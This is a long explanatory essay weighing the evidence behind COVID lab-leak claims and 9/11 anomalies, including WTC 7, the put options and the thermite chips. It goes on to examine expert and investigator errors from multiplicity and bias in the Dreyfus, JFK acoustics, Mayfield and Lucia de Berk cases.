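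Unlike the WHO's advisers, the White House presents a leak as the pandemic's true origin on its web page *Lab Leak* (2025). Carlson (2026) reported in July, in *Animal spillover?*, that the release of pandemic diaries by Anthony Fauci, a leading government scientist at the time, had revived the debate. In November, Kamb (2026) reported in *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* that a retired officer disputed the government's claim that it could not release more intelligence records.

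Many people find China's secrecy the most suspicious detail. WHO asked China for information about work and safety at Wuhan's laboratories, but also for genetic sequences from early patients and details of the animals sold in Wuhan's markets. China has provided none of it. A government might withhold all of this to hide a laboratory leak, to protect its wildlife trade, or because it dislikes outside investigations. The secrecy probably favors a leak slightly, since an innocent laboratory's records could help clear it. Records showing that the laboratory had a nearly identical virus before the outbreak would be much stronger evidence.

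## The September 11 attacks: the alleged anomalies examined

On September 11, 2001, nineteen al-Qaeda members hijacked four airliners. They crashed two into the World Trade Center's twin towers in New York and a third into the Pentagon, and the fourth crashed in a Pennsylvania field. The attacks killed 2,977 people besides the hijackers. Some who dispute the official account think American officials planned the attacks or let them happen, perhaps partly because nineteen men with knives seem too small a cause for such a disaster.

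The 9/11 Commission (2004) investigated the plot and the government's response. According to its *Notes*, dozens of agencies and other organizations gave the Commission more than 2.5 million pages of material and over 1,000 hours of audiotape. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, investigated the buildings and gathered about 7,000 photographs and 7,000 video clips of the twin towers. Its main technical report on a third building, NIST (2008), is 796 pages long. If one page in 10,000 looked odd for an innocent reason, the Commission's material alone would contain at least 250 such pages.

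### World Trade Center 7

The third building was World Trade Center 7, a 47-story office building across the street from the north tower. No plane hit it, but it collapsed at 5:20 that afternoon. In videos it drops quickly and fairly evenly, as in a controlled demolition. NIST agreed that this was the first known total collapse of a tall building caused mainly by fire.

According to NIST, debris from the north tower hit 7 World Trade Center, severing seven exterior columns and starting fires. Six floors burned for hours because the sprinklers there depended on water mains that had stopped working. The heat made floor beams expand and push a girder off its seat at Column 79, one of 82 columns. Floors around the column fell, which left it without sideways support over nine stories, and it buckled. The failure spread through the interior from east to west, and the outer frame came down last.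 In NIST's simulation, the outside started to fall 6.9 seconds after the interior began to fail. Videos support this order because they show a rooftop structure sinking into the building before the walls move.

The best argument against this account concerns how fast the building fell. In August 2008, NIST told the public that it had not been in free fall. NIST's draft *Final Report on the Collapse of World Trade Center Building 7* (2008) said the top 18 stories took 40 percent longer to fall than they would have with nothing underneath. David Chandler, a physics teacher, measured the fall himself from videos and objected that this average hid a period of free fall.

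He was right, and the version published that November divides the fall into three stages. The north face moved slowly for 1.75 seconds, fell about eight stories (32 meters) at the acceleration of gravity for about 2.25 seconds, and then met more resistance. The agency said in its announcement, *NIST releases final WTC 7 investigation report* (2008), that the revisions did not alter its major findings.

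An object that crushes something as it falls loses energy and accelerates more slowly than in free fall, so the columns below must have offered almost no resistance for those eight stories. Skeptics conclude that explosives had removed them. NIST answered that the interior had already collapsed and that the outer columns had buckled during the first stage, after which they could support very little. This explanation is reasonable, but the simulation tests it only roughly. It reproduced a kink that appeared in the north face two or three seconds into the fall, but NIST said later movement was "beyond the reliability of the physics in the model."

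Skeptics have other fair complaints. NIST had no steel it could identify as coming from the building, did not test for explosive residue, and withheld some of its computer files, saying their release might endanger the public. It did calculate that the smallest charge able to break Column 79 would have produced 130 to 140 decibels half a mile away, about as loud as standing next to a jet engine. No witness reported such a noise, and no recording of the collapse contains it. Firefighters had also given up on saving the building hours earlier, so some people at the scene were not surprised when it collapsed.

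### The University of Alaska study

After a four-year study at the University of Alaska Fairbanks, Hulsey, Quan and Xiao (2020) concluded in *A Structural Reevaluation of the Collapse of World Trade Center 7* that fire did not cause the collapse and that nearly every column must have failed at almost the same time. Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth, which campaigns against the official account, paid for the study, according to the *University of Alaska Building 7 Report*. The funding is a reason to check the work carefully, although people who suspect the government can say the same of NIST. The Alaska team was more open than NIST in one respect, because the university's project page, which has the same title as the study, offers 256 gigabytes of the team's files to anyone.

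A critic who uses the name Oystein reviewed the draft on Metabunk, a forum run by Mick West. In *Comments on the Draft Report*, Oystein objected that the team had considered the effects of fire on only two floors, 12 and 13, and had not modeled how those effects developed over time. NIST had found lasting fires on six floors, and weakened connections and buckled beams from Floor 8 to Floor 14. A model that heats only two floors might show that NIST was wrong about one girder, but it can't rule out that fire brought the building down in some other way.

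To simulate simultaneous failure, the team removed the columns in its model, and the building then fell much as it does in the videos. Few people would dispute that a building would fall this way if it lost its columns, but the simulation doesn't show what removed them.

Engineers also studied the collapse for a lawsuit over the loss of an electrical substation underneath the building. The insurers who sued claimed that poor design had caused the collapse. Hulsey and colleagues recount that experts working with the engineering firms Arup and Nordenson supported that claim, and that Arup focused on the same girder as NIST. Another engineering firm, Thornton Tomasetti, investigated for lawyers representing the developer, Silverstein Properties. The two sides disagreed about the details, but both blamed fire. A company accused of bad design would normally welcome evidence that someone had blown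 up its building, though this won't persuade skeptics who suspect the developer of taking part.

In April 2020, Architects & Engineers for 9/11 Truth (2020) and others formally asked NIST to correct its report, and NIST refused. Nobody saw what happened inside the building, so the exact order in which its parts failed will probably stay uncertain. The evidence that fire caused the collapse is much stronger than the evidence that it began at any particular girder.

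### The airline put options

A put option gives its owner the right to sell a stock at a fixed price, so it gains value when the stock falls. On September 6 and 7, traders bought 4,744 puts on the parent company of United Airlines, compared with 396 calls, which gain value when a stock rises. On September 10, they bought 4,516 puts and 748 calls on the parent company of American Airlines. The next day, hijackers seized two planes from each airline, and both stocks lost about 40 percent of their value when the market reopened.

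Federal investigators traced these trades, which looked like the work of someone who knew about the attacks in advance. Snopes quotes the Commission's finding that a single American institution with "no conceivable ties to al Qaeda" had bought 95 percent of the United puts on September 6. The institution's trading strategy also included buying 115,000 shares of American. Someone who knew that hijackers were about to crash American's planes would have had little reason to buy its stock. Much of the trading in American puts came from readers of an investment newsletter that had recommended them on Sunday, September 9.

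In *Unusual Option Market Activity and the Terrorist Attacks of September 11, 2001* (2006), the economist Allen Poteshman compared the trading with the normal range of activity in the options market. His measures based on the ratio between different kinds of trades showed nothing unusual, but put buying alone was abnormally high. He had good reason to take the second result seriously, because buying puts is the simplest way to profit from knowing about an attack. He concluded that the pattern was consistent with investors having traded on advance knowledge.

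This study and the Commission can both be right, though people sometimes present the study as a refutation. One large investor and a popular newsletter could easily cause an unusual amount of put buying, and the trading volume can't show why anyone bought. Suspicious-looking trading could also have occurred by chance, because it could have appeared in many companies and on several days. If each company has an unusually heavy day of put buying once in a hundred trading days, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such day for either airline in the four trading days before the attacks was about 8 percent. If heavy trading in any of ten insurers or banks would also have aroused suspicion, the chance rises to 38 percent.

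The Commission did not name the investor or the newsletter, and outsiders can no longer check the evidence summarized in its footnote. *SEC* (2015), a blog post, reproduces a reply from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates the stock market, to a magazine editor's request for the records. The agency told him that the government had destroyed the ones that might have answered his request. Agencies often destroy old files, but it was careless to destroy these.

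### Red and gray chips in the dust

Thermite is a mixture of aluminum and iron oxide that burns hot enough to melt steel. In 2009 the Danish chemist Niels Harrit and eight colleagues published *Active Thermitic Material Discovered in Dust from the 9/11 World Trade Center Catastrophe*. They examined four samples of dust and found tiny chips with a red layer on a gray one. The red layer contained iron oxide, aluminum, silicon and carbon. The chips they heated ignited at about 430°C and left small spheres rich in iron. Several of the researchers already supported the demolition theory.

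The ingredients are common in rust-resistant paint, which often contains iron oxide as a red pigment and kaolin, a clay made largely of aluminum, silicon and oxygen. The thermite and paint explanations differ mainly over the aluminum, which must be a pure metal in thermite but is chemically bound in clay. Harrit and his colleagues soaked a chip in a solvent and reported that some of its aluminum was metallic.

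When they heated four of the chips, two released 6 and 7.5 kilojoules per gram, but thermite can release at most about 3.9. Something else must have been burning, as they acknowledged, and the resin in paint would burn in the air they used. They could have repeated the test in a gas without oxygen, where paint would not burn but thermite would still react, because it gets its oxygen from the iron oxide.

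In 2012 James Millette, a microscopist who specializes in dust, analyzed chips that fitted the published description. He found epoxy resin, iron oxide and kaolin on carbon steel, with no metallic aluminum. Chris Mohr, an opponent of the demolition theory, commissioned the analysis with donated money. Millette did not publish it in a scientific journal, and Harrit's supporters say that Millette tested different chips and did not repeat the original heating test. The editor of the journal that published the original paper resigned and said it had appeared without her permission. Paint remains the better explanation, because the buildings contained a great deal of painted steel.

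The paper *The NIST Analyses A Close Look at WTC 7* argues that the reactive material and signs of molten iron in the debris invalidate NIST's conclusions. This evidence is hard to reconcile with the argument that the building's free fall required dozens of columns to be cut at the same moment. Ordinary thermite could explain why nobody heard an explosion, but it melts through steel too slowly to cut that many columns at once, and a material that acted fast enough would probably have been loud.

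### The BBC's early report

Around five o'clock on September 11, more than twenty minutes before Building 7 fell, the BBC announced that it had collapsed. Jane Standley, a reporter in New York, discussed the collapse on live television while the building was still standing behind her. Some viewers later concluded that the BBC had read out a script too early.

By then firefighters had been expecting the building to fall for hours. Almost an hour earlier, CNN had reported that the building "has either collapsed or is collapsing." Reuters later explained that it had picked up a false local report of the collapse and withdrawn it once the mistake became clear. News organizations repeated other false reports that day, including one of a car bomb outside the State Department. The BBC added to the suspicion by losing its tapes of the broadcast, which it later found on the wrong shelf.

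Nobody seems to have established who first said that the building had fallen, but that person could easily have misheard a warning that it was about to fall. Plotters would have gained nothing by telling journalists in advance, since reporters would cover the collapse of a skyscraper anyway. So although the broadcast is very odd to watch, it gives little reason to suspect a plot.

### The damage to the Pentagon

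American Airlines Flight 77 was a Boeing 757 with a wingspan of almost 125 feet. Some photographs of the Pentagon appear to show a hole much narrower than that, with little recognizable wreckage on the lawn. In 2002 the French writer Thierry Meyssan argued that no airliner had hit the building, and others suggested that a missile had.

The small hole in the Pentagon's wall was only part of the damage, which was roughly a hundred feet wide at ground level, where smoke and spray from fire hoses hid much of the wall. Engineers from the American Society of Civil Engineers concluded in 2003 that an airliner could have caused this damage. Most of the plane went inside the building and broke up there, but the outer parts of the wings did not get through the wall.

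Other evidence also indicates that a plane hit the Pentagon. Many people saw the plane, which knocked down several light poles on its approach. Searchers recovered its flight recorders from the building, and pathologists identified the remains of nearly everyone on board. The Commission's *Staff Report* (2004) gives a chronology of the flight. A missile theory has to explain all this evidence and what happened to the plane and its passengers.

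Skeptics often ask why no video clearly shows the plane that hit the Pentagon. The security camera whose pictures the government released took about one picture a second. The 9/11 Commission put the plane's speed at 530 miles per hour, so it would have traveled almost 780 feet between pictures. Skeptics have also asked how Hani Hanjour, whose flight instructors thought poorly of him, could have made a wide descending turn and hit the building. But he did not have to land the plane, and the Pentagon is one of the largest office buildings in the world.

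### Two hijackers in California

Other details that seemed suspicious turned out to involve serious government failures. In January 2000 the CIA followed Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi to a meeting of suspected terrorists in Malaysia. It discovered that Mihdhar had an American visa, and by March it had a report that Hazmi had flown to Los Angeles. Nobody put either man on the State Department's watchlist until late August 2001. On September 11, both were on the plane that hit the Pentagon.

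The 9/11 Commission found that an FBI agent working at the CIA drafted a message telling the FBI about Mihdhar's visa, but a CIA officer told colleagues to hold it, and they never sent it. When the FBI finally began looking for Mihdhar, it treated the search as routine. The CIA's inspector general later found that 50 to 60 people at the agency had read at least one cable about the two men's travel. A congressional inquiry found that the men's landlord in San Diego for part of 2000 had been an FBI informant.

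The failure to pass on the message about the two men is well documented and easy to cite as evidence that the government wanted the attacks to succeed, but the reason for it is still uncertain. The officers involved said they could not remember why they had held the message back. The Commission blamed unclear responsibilities and agencies that did not share what they knew. Richard Clarke, a former White House counterterrorism chief, later suggested that the CIA had kept quiet because it was trying to recruit the men, but he offered no direct evidence, and the agency denied it.

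### The military's false timeline

Many people wondered why the Air Force had not intercepted any of the planes. In May 2003, officers of NORAD, the command that defends North American airspace, told the Commission that civilian air traffic officials had reported the hijackings of United Flight 93 at 9:16 and American Flight 77 at 9:24. On this account, the military had 47 minutes' warning before Flight 93 crashed and almost 14 minutes' warning before Flight 77 hit the Pentagon.

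The 9/11 Commission found that both times were wrong. Flight 93 was still flying normally at 9:16, and the hijackers did not attack until 9:28. The 9:24 message was about American Flight 11, not Flight 77. It mistakenly reported that Flight 11, which had hit the north tower 38 minutes earlier, was still in the air and heading for Washington, and fighters took off to look for it. The military learned about Flight 93 only after it had crashed.

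The Commission had to subpoena tapes and other records from the military and the aviation authorities. Some of its staff suspected that officials had deliberately misled them, and the Commission referred the matter to the inspectors general of the departments involved. The Pentagon's inspector general reported that the false statements had not been deliberate and blamed poor record keeping.

Skeptics were right to distrust the military's timeline, but the corrected timeline weakens the theory that officers held back the fighters on purpose. The military had about nine minutes' notice of the first hijacking and no useful notice of the others. Its false account made the failure to intercept the planes look stranger than it was, because it implied that the fighter pilots had more time than they did.

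### The Saudi contacts

A joint inquiry by the House and Senate intelligence committees finished its report in December 2002, but the Bush administration kept 28 pages secret. These concerned people in the United States who had helped some of the hijackers and who might have had links to the Saudi government. Most of this material became public in July 2016. The pages listed leads that investigators had not yet fully checked. By then, the 9/11 Commission had found no evidence that the Saudi government as an institution, or senior Saudi officials individually, had funded al-Qaeda.

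Victims' families have been suing Saudi Arabia for more than twenty years. A federal judge, George Daniels, dismissed the claims in 2015 because foreign governments are usually immune from such suits. Congress then changed the law, and the case resumed. In August 2025, Daniels ruled that it could go ahead (*In re Terrorist Attacks on September 11, 2001*).

The ruling centers on two men employed by the Saudi government in California. Fahad al-Thumairy was an imam in Los Angeles with diplomatic status, and Omar al-Bayoumi was officially a student in San Diego. About two weeks after Hazmi and Mihdhar landed in Los Angeles, Bayoumi met them in a restaurant there. He says he overheard them speaking Arabic and talked with them for two minutes. His companion remembered a half-hour conversation, but also told investigators he thought the meeting was a coincidence.

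Within days, the two hijackers were in San Diego, where Bayoumi took them to his apartment complex. He filled out their rental applications, co-signed their lease and wrote a check for their first payment, which they repaid. He said that Muslims often helped newcomers in this way, but could not recall doing as much for anyone else. The complex's manager said Bayoumi had asked about vacancies five or six times before they arrived. He may have been preparing for them, but he could also reportedly earn a referral fee of one or two hundred dollars for finding a tenant.

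Bayoumi and Thumairy called each other that January, and Bayoumi made many calls to Saudi officials around the time the hijackers arrived. Thumairy denies that he knew Bayoumi. Saudi Arabia suggested that the calls concerned religious and administrative matters and that Ramadan explained some of them. Ramadan ended about a week before the hijackers landed, so it can explain only the earlier calls. There is no record of what anyone said. To judge the calls, we would need to know how often the two men made similar calls in other months.

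Investigators also found a page in Bayoumi's home with a drawing of an airplane and equations about its height and distance. Daniels considered this the most telling evidence that Bayoumi knew about the attacks. Saudi Arabia's lawyers suggested it might have been connected with his son's homework. Daniels found that unconvincing, but people keep many odd pieces of paper, and investigators found this one by searching a suspect's belongings.

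Daniels did not accept everything the families' lawyers presented. They described a party at the hijackers' apartment as a welcome for them, but he thought the video showed an ordinary social gathering. They also said that Bayoumi had filmed the U.S. Capitol as a possible target. Daniels concluded only that Bayoumi had visited Washington and filmed the city, including things unrelated to the government. In both cases, the lawyers treated their interpretation of an ambiguous recording as if it were part of the recording, as people did with the photographs of the Umbrella Man.

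Some of the judge's reasoning is open to a similar objection. He found the inferences against the two men compelling "in the absence of an alternative innocent explanation," but people are bad at thinking of innocent explanations for what strangers did decades ago. He stressed that his findings were preliminary and concerned only whether the court could hear the case. *District Court Denies Saudi Arabia's Motion to Dismiss 9/11 Claims*, a legal analysis, explains that the families would still have to prove at trial that Saudi Arabia was liable.

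Saudi Arabia appealed. According to ProPublica, it has long rejected the claims. Neumeister (2026) reported in *Federal appeals judges don't reveal how they'll rule on Saudi Arabia's effort* that three appeals judges heard arguments in New York on October 7, 2026, but did not say when they would rule. They do not appear to have ruled by early December.

### Which details led to more evidence

The unsent CIA message, the military's timeline and the Saudi contacts became more convincing as investigators examined them, because they led to records that other people had made at the time for other reasons. The CIA's cables matched the hijackers' travel. Tapes from air traffic control and the military agreed with each other and contradicted the officers' testimony. The lease, bank records and phone calls connected Bayoumi to the hijackers or to Saudi officials, whatever his motives were.

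Investigators also came across Bayoumi in a different way from the Umbrella Man. His name was on the hijackers' lease; they did not pick him out from thousands of Saudis in California because he had behaved oddly. Very few people had given the hijackers that much help, so there were far fewer chances for an innocent person to attract suspicion, although searching his calls and papers for oddities created more such chances.

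The evidence on the put options pointed to an investor and a newsletter that had nothing to do with the attacks. At the Pentagon, the flight recorders and human remains confirmed the official account. The BBC's mistake came from a false news report. Each case raised a reasonable question that investigators largely answered, but the details stayed on lists of anomalies, where new readers may not see the answers.

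Building 7 is the hardest case to classify, because Chandler's measurements of its free fall forced NIST to correct its account. But nobody has found the other evidence a demolition should have left, such as workers who installed the charges, tenants who noticed them opening the walls, or parts of the detonators. Skeptics are partly right that no official body with the power to demand documents looked very hard for such evidence, and NIST should have tested for residue. Still, preparing an occupied skyscraper for demolition would have involved many people, and after 25 years nobody has come forward with evidence of having taken part.

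## When experts and investigators read patterns into noise

Official investigators search the same large records as the people who doubt them, and coincidences can mislead both groups. An investigator's mistake often does more harm, because a court or a government may act on it.

### The handwriting in the Dreyfus case

In 1894, French intelligence officers obtained a letter from a wastepaper basket in the German embassy in Paris. It listed secret military documents that the writer was passing to Germany. The officers decided that Captain Alfred Dreyfus, who was Jewish, had written it, and a court-martial sentenced him to life imprisonment on Devil's Island. The real author was another officer, Esterhazy.

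Handwriting experts had disagreed about the letter. The most famous of them was Alphonse Bertillon, head of identification for the Paris police, who had invented a system for identifying people by their body measurements. According to *Revisiting Dreyfus* (Kaye, 2007), Bertillon claimed that Dreyfus had written the letter to look like a forgery of his own handwriting. On this theory, both the similarities and the differences between the letter and Dreyfus's normal writing counted against him.

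Bertillon also looked at where repeated long words began and ended on the page. Among 26 beginnings and endings, he found four coincidences. He put the chance of each at 0.2 and multiplied to get 0.2⁴, or 0.0016.

In 1904 France's highest court asked three mathematicians to examine his work. Darboux, Appel and Poincaré (1904), in *Report of the Experts*, pointed out that 0.0016 is the chance of four coincidences in four tries, whereas Bertillon had 26. If the tries are independent, the chance of at least four is:

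1 − [0.8²⁶ + 26(0.2)(0.8)²⁵ + 325(0.2)²(0.8)²⁴ + 2,600(0.2)³(0.8)²³] ≈ 0.79

The mathematicians calculated the probability as 0.7. (Kaye repeats this figure for four coincidences out of thirteen, but the probability of that would be about 0.25.) On Bertillon's own assumptions, chance would produce 5.2 coincidences on average, so he found slightly fewer than he should have expected.

When someone pointed out the error, Bertillon replied that there were more than four coincidences and that each was less likely than 0.2. The mathematicians answered that his reasoning was still wrong because he was calculating the probability of a coincidence "which you chose precisely because you noticed it." He was overlooking the problem of multiplicity by ignoring all the other coincidences he would have counted had they appeared. The mathematicians added that none of a million other documents would show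 the same peculiarities, but 900,000 would show different ones that looked just as remarkable.

They also cited Major Corps, another believer in the forgery theory, against Bertillon. Corps had found his own coincidences that he thought chance could not explain, but they pointed to a different method of forgery. The two methods were incompatible, so at least one man had collected a long list of "impossible" coincidences that meant nothing.

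Bertillon's measurements were also unreliable, because he worked from a reconstruction of the letter that was often wrong by half a millimeter and sometimes by one or two. The mathematicians complained that he treated a coincidence as evidence of guilt and the lack of one as even stronger evidence, which he took to show that the writer was trying to avoid suspicion.

Kaye disputes the common claim that bad mathematics overwhelmed the court in the Dreyfus case, and the record mostly supports him. The judges in 1894 seem to have found Bertillon incomprehensible. Most accounts say an intelligence officer persuaded them by announcing that an "honorable person" had called Dreyfus a traitor. Army officers also fabricated evidence. A second court-martial convicted Dreyfus in 1899, although it had a letter from Poincaré describing "colossal errors" in Bertillon's analysis. The high court annulled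 the verdict in 1906.

### The sound of a fourth shot

The House committee that found the Umbrella Man concluded in 1979 that two gunmen had probably fired at Kennedy. Its main evidence was a recording of Dallas police radio. An officer's microphone had stuck open for about five minutes around the time of the assassination, and the committee believed the microphone was on a motorcycle in the motorcade. Nobody can hear gunfire on the recording, so acoustic analysts searched it for bursts of noise that might be a shot followed by its echoes.

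The committee's report, which the National Archives has published online, describes their method. The analysts found six bursts of sound that might have been gunshots. In August 1978 they had marksmen in Dealey Plaza, where Kennedy was hit, fire test shots from Oswald's window and the grassy knoll. They recorded 12 shots with 36 microphones, which gave them 432 echo patterns, and compared each pattern with the six bursts, making 2,592 comparisons. Fifteen scored high enough to count as matches. The analysts rejected six of these as false, in one case because the gunman would have had to fire away from the president's car. Only one of the remaining nine matched a test shot from the knoll, and the chief analyst, James Barger, put the chance that it was a real shot at 50 percent.

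Two other analysts, Mark Weiss and Ernest Aschkenasy, then calculated the echoes expected for many positions of the gunman and the motorcycle. They adjusted the positions until the predicted echoes matched the recording to within a thousandth of a second, compared with six thousandths in the first test. This raised the estimate to 95 percent.

*Echo correlation analysis and the acoustic evidence in the Kennedy assassination revisited* (Thomas, 2001) shows how the analysts arrived at 95 percent. They calculated that random noise would match the echoes for any one microphone position about three times in 10,000. Allowing for 180 possible positions raised the chance of a false match to about 5 percent, which they subtracted from 100. They did not correct for also being free to vary the gunman's assumed position.

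The subtraction was also a mistake, because a 5 percent chance that noise would match does not mean a 95 percent chance that the sound was a shot. By Bayes' rule, that would follow only if a shot from the knoll had been 50 percent likely beforehand and a real shot was certain to match. Someone who had put the chance of a knoll gunman at 10 percent should have raised it to about 68 percent. Barger had already estimated a 50 percent chance, but he based that on the same sounds, so it was not independent evidence.

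The Justice Department asked the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to review the work. In 1982 its committee unanimously rejected the 95 percent figure. It criticized the analysts for, among other things, leaving out control tests. Weiss and Aschkenasy had not had time to try their method on the three bursts attributed to Oswald's rifle. They could also have tried it on ordinary static from another part of the recording. If the method had found "shots" there too, that would have shown that a match was weak evidence of gunfire.

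The council's committee put the chance of a false match at about 22 percent. Thomas, an insect researcher who defended the knoll shot, argued that it was at most 3.7 percent and preferred an estimate of about 1 in 100,000. The highest and lowest figures differ by a factor of about 20,000, although everyone used the same recording. The differences came from decisions such as whether to count two nearly simultaneous echoes as one match or two, and how much to deduct for each quantity the analysts had adjusted.

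### When the sounds were recorded

The timing of the sounds was a better test. Steve Barber, a member of the public in Ohio, noticed a faint voice on the recording at the same point as the supposed shots. The council's committee identified it as the sheriff saying "Hold everything secure." He had said this on the other police channel about a minute after the police chief ordered the motorcade to the hospital, and the open microphone had picked it up. The sounds therefore came about a minute too late to be the shots that hit Kennedy.

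Thomas suggested that the recording needle had jumped backward and put the sheriff's words in the wrong place. He instead lined up the channels using another overheard message, from a patrolman asking about traffic on Stemmons Freeway. He calculated that this message came 180 seconds after the hospital order on one channel and 179 seconds after the supposed shots on the other, which would mean the shots and the order nearly coincided.

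He also noted that five of the bursts best matched microphones that were in the right order along the motorcade's route, which would happen by chance only once in 120 times. This is probably the best argument for the acoustic evidence, though some bursts matched more than one microphone equally well, so there was some choice about which match to use.

In *Synchronization of the acoustic evidence in the assassination of President Kennedy* (2005), Linsker, Garwin and colleagues measured the recordings again. Four of the five authors had served on the council's committee, so they were defending their own work, but they reported errors in it as well as in Thomas's. The committee had wrongly subtracted 18 seconds for places where the needle repeated a groove. Thomas had relied on the resulting figure and had also failed to correct one channel for its playback speed. The new measurements put the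 supposed shots after the hospital order whichever message they used.

| Overheard message | Time after the hospital order | Time after the first supposed shot | Delay from the order to the "shot" |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hold everything secure" | 67.7 seconds | 6.6 seconds | 61 seconds |
| Question about Stemmons Freeway | At least 210.8 seconds | 179.5 seconds | At least 31 seconds |

The second row gives minimum times because the recorder on that channel switched itself off during long silences. About 30 seconds of unrecorded silence would explain the difference between the two rows.

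Thomas replied, and Linsker, Garwin and colleagues answered him in *Acoustic synchronization* (2006). The timing evidence is still much stronger than any of the calculated odds, because the sheriff would not have given that order before the shooting. If the sounds came after the shooting, their resemblance to gunfire doesn't matter. As Linsker and colleagues point out, the timing evidence removes the acoustic evidence for a second gunman but cannot prove that there wasn't one.

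### Matching the bullet fragments

The House committee also used a scientific test that supported the official account. The chemist Vincent Guinn measured the composition of five bullet fragments from the assassination and testified that they came from only two bullets. This fitted the conclusion that two of Oswald's shots had hit Kennedy.

Guinn's argument depends on how often different bullets have similar compositions. *Chemical and forensic analysis of JFK assassination bullet lots* (2007), by Clifford Spiegelman and colleagues, tested this with ten bullets from each of three boxes of the same brand. It found that chance matches with the assassination fragments on two chemical elements were not "extraordinarily rare." Guinn's measurements therefore could not rule out that the fragments came from three bullets, even though they looked as if they came from two.

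In *Letter to the editor. NAA and JFK* (2008), a critic named Fiorentino objected that even a third bullet would not imply a second gunman, since Oswald could have hit with all three of his shots. Spiegelman, Tobin and James (2008) replied in *Response to the Letter to the Editor* by quoting a well-known book that supports the official account. According to the book, a separate bullet for Governor John Connally, who was riding in front of Kennedy, would have required a second shooter, because Oswald could not have fired again in 1.4 seconds. Fiorentino had a point, though, because a third bullet could have struck at another moment. The original paper did not claim there was a second gunman. It recommended measuring more elements in the fragments, which could show whether they came from more than two bullets.

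### Brandon Mayfield's fingerprint

In March 2004, bombs on commuter trains in Madrid killed more than 190 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. After a computer search, FBI examiners decided that the print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. The Spanish police disagreed and later matched the print to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. By the time the FBI withdrew its identification, Mayfield had spent 14 days in custody, according to the Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General. The FBI apologized to him and his family.

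*A Review of the FBI's Handling of the Brandon Mayfield Case* (2006) found that the two prints were unusually similar. This was partly because of how the FBI had found Mayfield. A search of an enormous database can turn up a "confusingly similar" print from the wrong person, according to a passage quoted by Forensic Resources. Suppose the database holds 400 million fingerprints, and one in 100 million would look very much like the one on the bag. The search should then find about four such prints even if the bomber's is not in the database. Such a resemblance would be strong evidence against someone police already suspected, but it is much weaker evidence against someone they found through the search.

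The inspectors also found that the examiners had reasoned backward from Mayfield's clear print. After seeing it, they began to find its features in blurred parts of the print from the bag. One whole section of that print did not match, and they attributed it to another finger. The Los Angeles Times' *Report Says Mistaken Arrest Was Due to FBI's Sloppy Work* (2006) quotes the inspector general as saying the examiners overlooked "important differences."

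Mayfield was a convert to Islam and had represented a convicted terrorism suspect. The examiners did not know this when they made the match, so it cannot explain the original error, but learning about it later may have made them slower to correct the mistake. According to ABC News' *FBI Problems Led to Wrongful Terror Arrest*, one examiner admitted that the laboratory might have been more skeptical if the print had matched someone like the "Maytag Repairman," a character in washing machine commercials.

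### Experiments on contextual bias

Contextual bias occurs when information about a case influences how an expert reads ambiguous physical evidence. In 2006 the cognitive scientist Itiel Dror and two colleagues tested it on five experienced fingerprint examiners. They showed each examiner a pair of prints and said it was the pair the FBI had wrongly matched in the Mayfield case. The prints were actually a pair that the same examiner had declared a match in real casework about five years earlier. Three examiners now said the prints did not match, one could not decide, and only one gave the same answer as before.

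The experiment tested only five people and had no comparison group, so some of them might have changed their minds without the false story. Dror and David Charlton, a fingerprint examiner, ran a second experiment that included a comparison. Six examiners each judged eight pairs of prints from their own past cases. Half the pairs came with misleading information, such as that the suspect had confessed. The examiners changed 4 of 24 decisions when they had this information and 2 of 24 when they did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiments show that examiners sometimes contradict their own earlier decisions, but how much context affects them remains very uncertain.

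One remedy is blind verification, in which a second examiner judges the prints without knowing what the first one concluded. The FBI examiners who checked the Mayfield match knew that a colleague had already made it. The best evidence for blind checking comes from a 2011 study by Bradford Ulery and colleagues, some of whom worked for the FBI. They gave 169 examiners about a hundred pairs of prints each. The examiners wrongly declared a match for only 0.1 percent of the pairs from different people, and no second examiner who saw the same pair repeated the mistake, so an independent check would have caught every false match. It would also have caught most of the wrongly rejected matches, which were much more common. However, the examiners knew they were in a study, and the researchers did not compare real laboratories with and without blind checks.

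Another remedy is to reveal information in stages. The examiner marks the features of the crime-scene print before seeing the suspect's print, and learns other facts about the case only if the work requires them. In a 2015 study by Ulery and colleagues, 170 examiners marked prints in this order. In 90 percent of the comparisons that ended in a match, the examiner added or removed features after seeing the second print. In the one false match, the examiner had added almost all of the matching features only after seeing the second print. Working in stages did not prevent this mistake, but it left a record that a supervisor could have used to catch it.

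### Lucia de Berk and 1 in 342 million

A Dutch court convicted the nurse Lucia de Berk of four murders and three attempted murders in 2003, and an appeal court raised the murder count to seven in 2004. *Healthcare serial killer or coincidence? (2022)* describes how colleagues had gossiped about her difficult childhood and striking personality before the investigation. Prosecutors also interpreted diary entries about a secret and a "compulsion" as sinister.

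At de Berk's first trial, a criminologist named Elffers testified that the chance of so many deaths and other incidents during her shifts was 1 in 342 million. *On the (ab)use of statistics in the legal case* (Meester, Collins and colleagues, 2008) explains that the calculation assumed an innocent de Berk would have had the same chance of an incident on each shift as any other nurse.

Elffers had calculated a p-value for each of three wards, meaning the probability that chance would give her at least as many incidents as she had. He then multiplied the three. *Statistical issues in Serial Killer Nurse cases* (2021) calls this an elementary error, because the product of several p-values is not itself a p-value. If a nurse worked on 20 wards and had an ordinary p-value of 0.5 on each, multiplying them would make her record look like a one-in-a-million event. Fisher's method, a standard way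 of combining p-values, changes Elffers's 1 in 342 million to about 1 in 1.6 million.

The assumption that all innocent nurses face the same risk mattered much more. Some nurses work more often with very sick patients or at times when patients are more likely to die. Gill, Groeneboom and de Jong (2010), in *Elementary Statistics on Trial (the case of Lucia de Berk)*, allowed for such differences and calculated from the same data that about 1 in 49 innocent nurses would have a record like de Berk's.

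Even 1 in 49 was probably too low, because the data were biased. According to *Data selection and confounding in the court case of Lucia de Berk* (2007), investigators counted incidents during de Berk's shifts but discarded others that happened when she was away. Several medical experts explicitly called an incident suspicious because she had been there.

Suppose a ward has 40 medical emergencies that a doctor could consider suspicious, and one nurse works a fifth of the shifts. We would expect eight of the emergencies to fall in her shifts by chance. If the hospital investigates only those eight, she will have been present at every "suspicious" incident. The probability of that would appear to be 0.2⁸, or about 1 in 390,000, even though nothing unusual has happened.

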